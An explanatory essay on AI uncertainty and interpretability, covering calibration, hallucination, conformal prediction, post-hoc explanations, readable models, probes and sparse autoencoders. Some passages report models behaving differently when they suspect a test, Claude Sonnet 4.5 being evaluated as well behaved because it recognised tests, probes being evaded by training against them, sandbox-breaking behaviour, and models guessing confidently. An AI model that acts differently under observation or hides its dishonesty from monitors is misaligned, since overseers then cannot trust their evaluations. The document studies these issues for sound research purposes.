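A low calibration error alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. The same model got 130 of its 200 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 65%, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores wouldn't have shown a user which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

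An AI model can be far too confident about which problems it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give its probability of success on each. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's stated probabilities averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. The calibration error was 0.51. The team also scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The model averaged 0.35, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

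Yet the forecasts were informative. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, and five of the other 70. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher rating about 71% of the time. The ratings could help a mathematician choose which problems to try first, but they are not reliable enough for planning a year's work.

The experiment's design partly explains the size of the overconfidence. The model picked problems on which its own estimate was high, so it will have picked many that it had overestimated, and the experiment provides no evidence about its forecasts below 50%. Still, selection alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 62%. Everyday questions are also much easier than open conjectures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of the models had better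 confidence scores than the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

Developers can correct some miscalibration without knowing what causes it. One of several methods listed in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adjusts the temperature in the softmax formula. The developer tests the model on questions with known answers and picks the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy. In the Feynman example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the confidence in "bongos" from 67% to 51%. "Bongos" still comes first, so the correction changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

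### Why models guess

The first stage of a language model's training should make it well calibrated, because overconfidence raises the training loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a certain token follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 90% has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is so high the other 30% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage and less so after later reinforcement learning.

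A calibrated model can still state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, with no sign of doubt. In one test, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Its answers, read in the day-month order requested, were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. A model with no information about a birthday should give each date a probability of about 0.3%. But the program still has to produce an answer, and the user sees a single date with no sign of how unlikely it is to be right.

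Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind are to be expected even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. So if the data don't contain enough information to sort the statements well, the model can't write reliably either. The exact relation is

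$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, $|V|/|E|$ is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. The last two terms are often small. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary training keeps $\delta$ low. A model that missorts 10% of birthday statements should then get close to 20% or more wrong when it writes them.

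Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from another. For facts like these, the error rate after basic training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of them. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed.

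Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that has a list of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but it predicts text badly and its $\delta$ is large. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already noted that later training tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. It is harder to explain why later training hasn't reduced hallucination further.

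Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to how tests are marked. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training for high scores encourages guessing. The researchers propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average by answering, so it does better to decline. The proof about basic training holds under its assumptions. The account of marking is a claim about what companies choose to optimise, and the best evidence for it is how models behave when a test penalises mistakes.

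### What the newest models do when they don't know

One such test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A model gains points for each right answer, loses the same number for each wrong one and scores nothing for declining, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

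Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 would therefore beat Carbon on an exam that counts only correct answers, but Carbon does better where mistakes matter. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which shows that current technology allows a model to decline to answer instead of guessing. However, a low rate doesn't require knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

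Anthropic's recent models guess more than their predecessors. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 raised its accuracy over Fable 5 from 65.4% to 67.2%, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per thousand questions, so the net score stayed level. In July, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. One would expect this pattern if developers mostly reward accuracy, though it could have other causes.

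### Comparing several answers

When a model offers no useful confidence of its own, a user can ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simply counting different answers would be misleading, since a model can put one fact in many ways. Semantic entropy gets around this by comparing meanings. A second model sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing, and the spread across the groups gives the measure:

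$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

$p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai fall into three groups, each with a third of the answers, so the entropy is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. If it had given the same date in three different wordings, the answers would form one group and the entropy would be zero.

The method catches invented answers well, because a model that makes up a date is unlikely to make up the same one twice. It misses errors that the model has learned. Large collections of text contain many false statements, and Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce them. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. When the answers disagree, all of them may still be wrong. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in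 ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. The model that groups the answers can make mistakes. The entropy score isn't a probability of error, so someone has to check it against known answers to find out what level should cause alarm.

### Guarantees and unfamiliar conditions

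Conformal prediction goes further by replacing a single answer with a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least as often as the user requires. Suppose a bank's model gives probabilities that a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default, and the bank will tolerate an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%. The procedure has four steps.

1. The bank takes 99 past loans that played no part in the model's training and whose outcomes it knows.
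2. It gives each loan a score: 1 minus the probability that the model had assigned to what really happened. A high score means the model was surprised.
3. It puts the scores in order from lowest to highest and finds the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 loans that is the 90th. Say this score is 0.8.
4. For a new borrower, it keeps every outcome whose score would be 0.8 or less, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 20%.

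If the model gives a new borrower 55% for repaying on time, 30% for repaying late and 15% for default, the set contains the first two. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{true outcome is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof involves ranking the new loan's score together with the 99 old ones. If the new loan is the same sort of loan as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however the model works, even if it is a black box or a bad model, although a bad model will often produce sets that are useless because they include every outcome.

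The guarantee is an average over all borrowers, so it can hold even when some of them have good reason to complain. If 90% of borrowers get a correct set 94% of the time and the other 10% get one only 54% of the time, the average is still 90%.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee requires the new loan to be the same sort of loan as the old ones. Technically, the data must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. If the bank collects its 99 loans in a boom and lends in a recession, this condition fails and the 90% is no longer guaranteed. The sets look the same as before, so the bank discovers the problem only when borrowers default, after it has made the loans.

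Statisticians call such a change distribution shift, and it undermines every other measurement described here. A model that was well calibrated on last year's questions may not be on this year's. Even a small change can matter for language models. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some models may answer wrongly because this is a rare version of a familiar trick riddle.

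Some models can now cause a shift between testing and real use themselves, because they can suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, test cases and real cases are not exchangeable, however carefully the testers choose them.

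### What a new model will be able to do

Developers face an even greater shift when they train a new model, since they have no outputs to measure until it exists. Abilities can change very quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in early 2026, and that Fable 5 reached 88% within months. Some people may have expected a jump of that size, but it leaves little time to prepare for abilities that turn out to be dangerous.

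Test scores can also overstate how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own capabilities index. A model's estimates of its own performance can be unreliable too. By its own estimates, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra should have solved about 54 of the 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues gave it, six times as many as it did.

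### What outputs alone can establish

People can measure and manage much of the uncertainty in AI while the model remains a black box, just as an insurer can set a fair price for car insurance without knowing why any particular driver will crash. Engineers can remove the variation between runs. Anyone with enough questions whose answers are known can measure a model's calibration, correct some of the miscalibration, and add a conformal guarantee. To that extent, "uncertain" is a weaker criticism of AI than "unexplainable".

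The insurer's prices become inaccurate when the roads change, and then it helps to know what causes crashes. Suppose two image classifiers both label 95% of a set of animal photographs correctly and make the same mistakes with the same confidence. One recognises cows by their shape and the other by the grass they stand on. Every measure that uses only these outputs, such as accuracy, calibration error or the size of the conformal sets, will be identical for both. Their outputs will differ when somebody photographs a cow on a beach. Testers can add beach photographs if they think of them, but they can't add conditions that nobody has thought of, and they would need an enormous number of trials to learn much about very rare failures. To know beforehand which classifier will fail, someone has to find out what each one is responding to.

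## Explaining one decision after it is made, and models simple enough to read

A person can test whether an image classifier is responding to the cow or to the grass in a photo by changing the picture and seeing whether the label changes. Most methods of explaining a single decision build on this idea. They produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program works out after the decision without changing the model. Nobody has to understand the model's weights, so a bank could already use one of these methods to explain why it refused a mortgage application.

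Suppose the bank's model scores every applicant, and the bank lends to those who score 60 or above. One applicant scores 52 and asks why.

### Changing the application and watching the score

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for a loan would run like this:

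1. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the application, some with more income, some with less debt.
2. It feeds each copy to the bank's model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the recorded scores.

If $x$ is the real application, $z$ a copy, $f$ the bank's model and $g$ the simple one, the program looks for the $g$ that minimises

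$$\sum_z e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

with a limit on how many inputs $g$ may use. $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With $\sigma = 1$, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of only 0.02. For the applicant with 52 points, the result might be that each extra £1,000 of income adds half a point and each extra £1,000 of debt takes off two.

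The method can expose a bad model that does well in tests. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from email headers, much as an image classifier can rely on the grass in photographs of cows. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

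However, someone has to choose $\sigma$, and the explanation can depend on that choice. If scores rise with income up to £40,000 and then level off, the explanation for an applicant who earns £39,000 will show a steep slope if the neighbourhood is small and a gentler one if it is large. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model bends sharply, there may be no weighted sum that fits it, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

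### Sharing out the points

SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. If $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the score the model would be expected to give when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the contribution of input $i$ is

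$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fractions make this an average over every order in which somebody could learn the inputs. Suppose a model has only two inputs, income and debt. The expected score is 50 when neither is known, 70 when only the applicant's income is known, 40 when only her debt is known, and 52 when both are known.

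| Order of learning | Income changes the score by | Debt changes the score by |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 − 50 = +20 | 52 − 70 = −18 |
| Debt, then income | 52 − 40 = +12 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +16 | −14 |

Her score is 2 points above the average because income adds 16 points and debt subtracts 14. Her income adds less to the score once her debt is known, and the averaging splits that interaction between the two inputs.

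Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out the points has three properties they wanted: the shares add up to the difference, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before.

The amount of arithmetic grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so programs usually sample some of them. They also need a value for the "unknown" inputs, and the usual shortcut takes values from other applicants as if all the inputs were independent. That can pair a student's income with a millionaire's mortgage, so the explanation depends on scores for applicants who are very unlikely to exist.

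Recent tests suggest that the sampling works reasonably well for simple models. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP's sampled values for a simple statistical model with the exact answers and found errors below 0.000005. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on a readable model whose most important inputs were known exactly. SHAP's ranking of the inputs scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, where 1 means the same ranking as the model's own. LIME scored about 0.63 however many samples it had, and it found only about six of the ten strongest inputs (an overlap score of 0.45).

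### Pictures that highlight the picture

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that matter most. The basic version uses the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much the score $S$ for a label would change if a pixel $x$ changed slightly. If the bank had a network that spotted forged payslips, the map might highlight the area around an altered number.

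Such maps look convincing, and for years researchers judged them largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them instead by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. An explanation of a network's decision ought to change when the network stops working. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that colours broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout, as did a hybrid of it and GradCAM.

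In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. A radiologist who saw the outline of a lung highlighted might well have concluded that the network was examining the lung.

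*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result by repeating the weight test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its map of the trained network highlighted the right object and its map of the random network did not. The original result therefore depended partly on the choice of pictures, since a photograph of a single bird has little to highlight except the bird. The test has still become a useful minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model designed to be interpretable, and randomising the weights changed that model's maps considerably.

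Even a correct saliency map leaves out most of the explanation, because it can show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same.

### "You would have been approved if..."

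A refused applicant may care more about what she could do next than about how much each factor contributed to the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her the smallest change that would have altered the decision. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have been offered one on £45,000. They had European data protection law in mind, and wanted an explanation that a company could give without revealing its model.

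To find the change, a program searches for an altered application $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and gets the desired score $y'$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The program raises $\lambda$ until the score is near enough to the target. $\text{MAD}_k$ measures how much input $k$ typically varies between people, and dividing by it makes pounds of income and years of employment comparable. If LIME's slopes hold over the whole range, the applicant with 52 points could reach 60 with £16,000 more income or £4,000 less debt. Suppose incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000. The distances are then 1.6 and 2, so the formula would select the increase in income, although she might find it far easier to pay off the debt. Wachter and her co-authors therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals.

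A big advantage of these explanations is that anyone with access to the model can check one by submitting the altered application. But an explanation can be true and still useless. In image networks, the nearest change that flips a label is often a faint speckle that no person can see. An explanation can also require a change the person cannot make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict the grades of law students, and the explanations for black students required changing their race to white. This was good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that mentions only income does not show that race played no part.

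### Hiding a biased model

The applicant's bank may also have reasons to want a flattering explanation, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how it could get one. LIME and SHAP both send the model artificial applications, which tend to look different from real ones. The researchers built classifiers that detected this difference and used only race or sex to decide real applications, but something harmless to decide artificial applications.

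In one test, a model classified 1,000 German loan applicants only by sex. LIME ranked a harmless input, loan payments relative to income, as the most important in 91% of the held-out cases. The version built to mislead SHAP succeeded in 85% of cases. On data about American defendants, LIME attributed decisions based on race to a meaningless input every time.

SHAP was harder to deceive. The classifier sometimes misclassified real applicants as artificial, so it reproduced the fully biased decisions for only 80% of the German applicants. A classifier designed to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence. It seems more reliable to skip the explanation and compare approval rates for men and women among real applicants, which would clearly reveal a model that used only sex. Wachter and her co-authors had already argued that large statistical comparisons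 are better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### Methods that disagree

Honest users also get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other showed it counting against.

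The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the American defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both worked with patches instead of single pixels. In a separate online study, 86% of responses indicated that people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

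Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Suppose a model adds half a point for each £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000 when the average is £40,000. The gradient is positive because more income would raise the score. The SHAP value is −5 because the applicant's below-average income lowers the score by five points. Both numbers are correct, but a customer who sees "income: negative" could easily misread it.

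*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried training models so that explanation methods would agree about them. This makes the data scientist's job easier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers a better basis for choosing between methods. It turned each method's explanations into a predictor and measured how well that predictor reproduced the black-box model's predictions. SHAP ranked first of four methods and LIME last, though LIME's score depended heavily on how the predictor combined the explanations.

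### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Although SHAP performs well there, it may still be unable to tell an applicant what to change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at this. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's contribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

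A model with income as its only input shows the difficulty. Say it gives the applicant a score of 52 and the one person she is compared with a score of 50. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so the contribution of income must be +2. Only these two end points enter the calculation, so the contribution is +2 whether the score rises or falls with income around the applicant's salary, and she can't tell from it whether a raise would help her.

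The theorem concerns a user who has to tell two kinds of model apart, say those in which more income helps and those in which it hurts. Let $p$ be the share of correct verdicts she can guarantee for the first kind and $q$ the share for the second. Then

$$p + q \le 1$$

which is what she would get by tossing a coin. The proof needs two assumptions. The comparison cases must include some outside the neighbourhood she is asking about, and the family of models must be flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but simple linear models do not, and SHAP works perfectly well on those.

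The theorem alone would not be very alarming, because a guarantee has to cover every model in the family, including strange ones that training might never produce. The experiments are more worrying. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested whether the explanations could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

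A simple solution is to test the model directly. To learn whether more income would help an applicant, one can raise the income figure and see how the score changes. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change too abruptly, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 queries would catch over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank's computer could run that many queries quickly. The theorem does not undermine counterfactual explanations, because they also come from running the model on an altered application.

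*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a further limit, which querying cannot remove. When two inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, income and house value might carry nearly the same information, so that one good model relies mainly on income and an equally good one on house value. A ranking that is faithful to each model will flip when the bank retrains, while one that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. The only other option is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

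Explanations matter even more in science, because researchers often use them to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of an accurate model cannot justify conclusions about the world. Accuracy shows that the model's predictions are right, and a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, but neither shows that the world works the way the model does. A bank might have an excellent model of loan default that relies on postcodes, and a flawless explanation of it, and still be wrong to think that moving house would make somebody repay. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from theory or experiment. Their argument is convincing, and it applies equally to models simple enough to read.

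### Rules short enough to read

Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the model, because the explanation could be used instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. For decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit, she would use a model that people can read directly.

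Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A computer found these rules from Florida court data:

| Check in this order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–20 and male | Arrest |
| Aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

On that data the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary program courts use, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. Because people can read the list, they can also object to its rules, and many would object to one that treats young men differently from young women.

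Another of her models works like a doctor's risk score. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 on release, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and adds points for various prior arrests. A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, a risk of 11.9%.

Such models look as if somebody had jotted them down, but finding them is hard computational work. The program that produced the rule list minimises

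$$\text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible lists that the program needed mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for Florida in under a minute.

Rudin also suggests that short models so often do well because limited data can usually be fit by many different models with nearly equal accuracy, and a large, varied collection probably includes a simple one. Having so many comparable models also makes rankings of correlated inputs unstable. A bank that picks a readable model will know exactly which inputs it uses, but an equally accurate model might have used others.

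### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, complicated models do not necessarily predict better than simple ones when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, as in a table of incomes, debts and missed payments. Her evidence includes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. A readable model predicted just as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

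The wider evidence mostly supports her, with exceptions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one study of 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes were slightly more accurate, and another on public policy that found no direct trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several kinds of model on seven datasets, scoring each from 0 to 1. On five datasets, the better of two old readable methods came within about 0.04 of XGBoost, a strong black box. On the other two it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19, gaps large enough to matter to a lender.

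Newer readable methods close much of this gap. XNNTab, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, cut the gap of 0.19 to 0.004 and the gap of 0.10 to 0.06. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) altered a large pretrained model for tables so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. Across 55 datasets, the altered model's accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of the original's. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted, and how much, but would still have to trust how the network measures similarity between borrowers. These models are readable in a much weaker sense than a list of three rules.

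Readable models may have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that aim for very compact models take significantly longer to train. They can also take more skilled labour. Rudin suspects that money matters more, since it is hard to charge for each use of three rules that anybody can copy. She suggests that companies selling a black box for serious decisions should at least have to report how well a readable model does. That seems a modest request for something like mortgage scoring, and it would let people compare the two models' performance instead of arguing about trade-offs in general.

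### Why this does not work for language models

Rudin's claim is about data whose columns already mean something, such as the perhaps twenty columns of a mortgage form. A single token in a letter means little without the others. Three rules can sort defendants into two groups, but no one has found a short list of rules that can write a letter. Single pixels also mean little on their own, but Rudin and her colleagues built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but they chose from a fixed list of bird species, while a language model has to handle whatever people type.

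Post-hoc methods do not scale well either. An exact Shapley calculation for a 1,000-token prompt would involve $2^{1000}$ subsets, far too many to compute. Sampling subsets reduces the computation, but deleting words at random produces text no one would write, so the explanation would describe the model's response to gibberish. These methods also explain one output token at a time, so a 300-token answer would need 300 explanations.

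Simple counterfactual tests still work. A bank that uses a language model to summarise applications can change the applicant's name, run each version many times and compare the results. This would show whether the name affects the summary, but somebody would have to look at the model's activations to see what it does with the name between reading it and writing its output.

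## Tracing the computation inside a language model

To see what a language model does with an applicant's name, a researcher who has the weights can easily record every activation the model computes while processing the applicant's file. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make sense of these numbers by reverse-engineering the network, much as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code. The least ambitious studies test only whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. In more ambitious work, researchers try to list all the information there, or to follow it through the layers to the word the model outputs.

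### Probes

A linear probe looks for one piece of information as a direction among the activations. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular guide, calls this "the dumbest possible technique" and explains it with a network of three neurons. Suppose a researcher runs many texts about cats through the network and the activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction $d$, and the probe measures how closely the activations $h$ for a new text point the same way:

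$$\cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot d}{|h|\,|d|}$$

Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.99, so the new text is probably about cats. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.10.

Researchers usually also collect texts that have nothing to do with cats, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

$p$ is the probability that the text is about cats. Training adjusts $b$ and the weights $w$, one for each activation, but does not change the language model. The trained probe needs so little arithmetic that a company could run it on every message its model handles.

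A probe depends on the examples used to train it, so a probe for cats trained on texts about pets may miss cats in biology or in metaphors. The gaps will probably be worse for a vague concept such as dishonesty. A probe can also stop working if developers train the model against it. Suppose they penalise the model whenever a probe for dishonesty fires, but still reward it for success on tasks where dishonesty helps. Training may then shift the concept to a direction the probe doesn't detect, and the probe's score will improve even though the model is just as dishonest.

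An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, a lending model might have two activations, one for the applicant's income and one for the applicant's sex, and output twice the income activation. A probe on the sex activation would identify the applicant's sex every time, even though the output doesn't depend on that activation. If the women in the sample earn less on average, a probe on the income activation would also predict sex better than chance. An auditor who can predict sex from the activations of a bank's model therefore has reason to look further, but doesn't yet have evidence of discrimination.

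To test for use, the researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. If $d$ has length 1, this removes whatever the activations contain in its direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where editing a model's activations changed its behaviour. Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for this recognition by comparing the activations from one pair of prompts. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%, so the model was evidently using the information.

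These experiments can overstate or understate the importance of what they remove. Subtracting a direction may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept, and Nanda and his co-authors say such side effects are hard to rule out. Removing one part of a computation may also hardly change the output, even though the model normally relies on that part, because later parts can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair.

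### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the features that someone chose to look for. Researchers who wanted a full list of a model's features turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from the model's activations without labels.

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, with negative values set to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

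$$L = |h - \hat{h}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and $\lambda$ controls how strong the penalty is.

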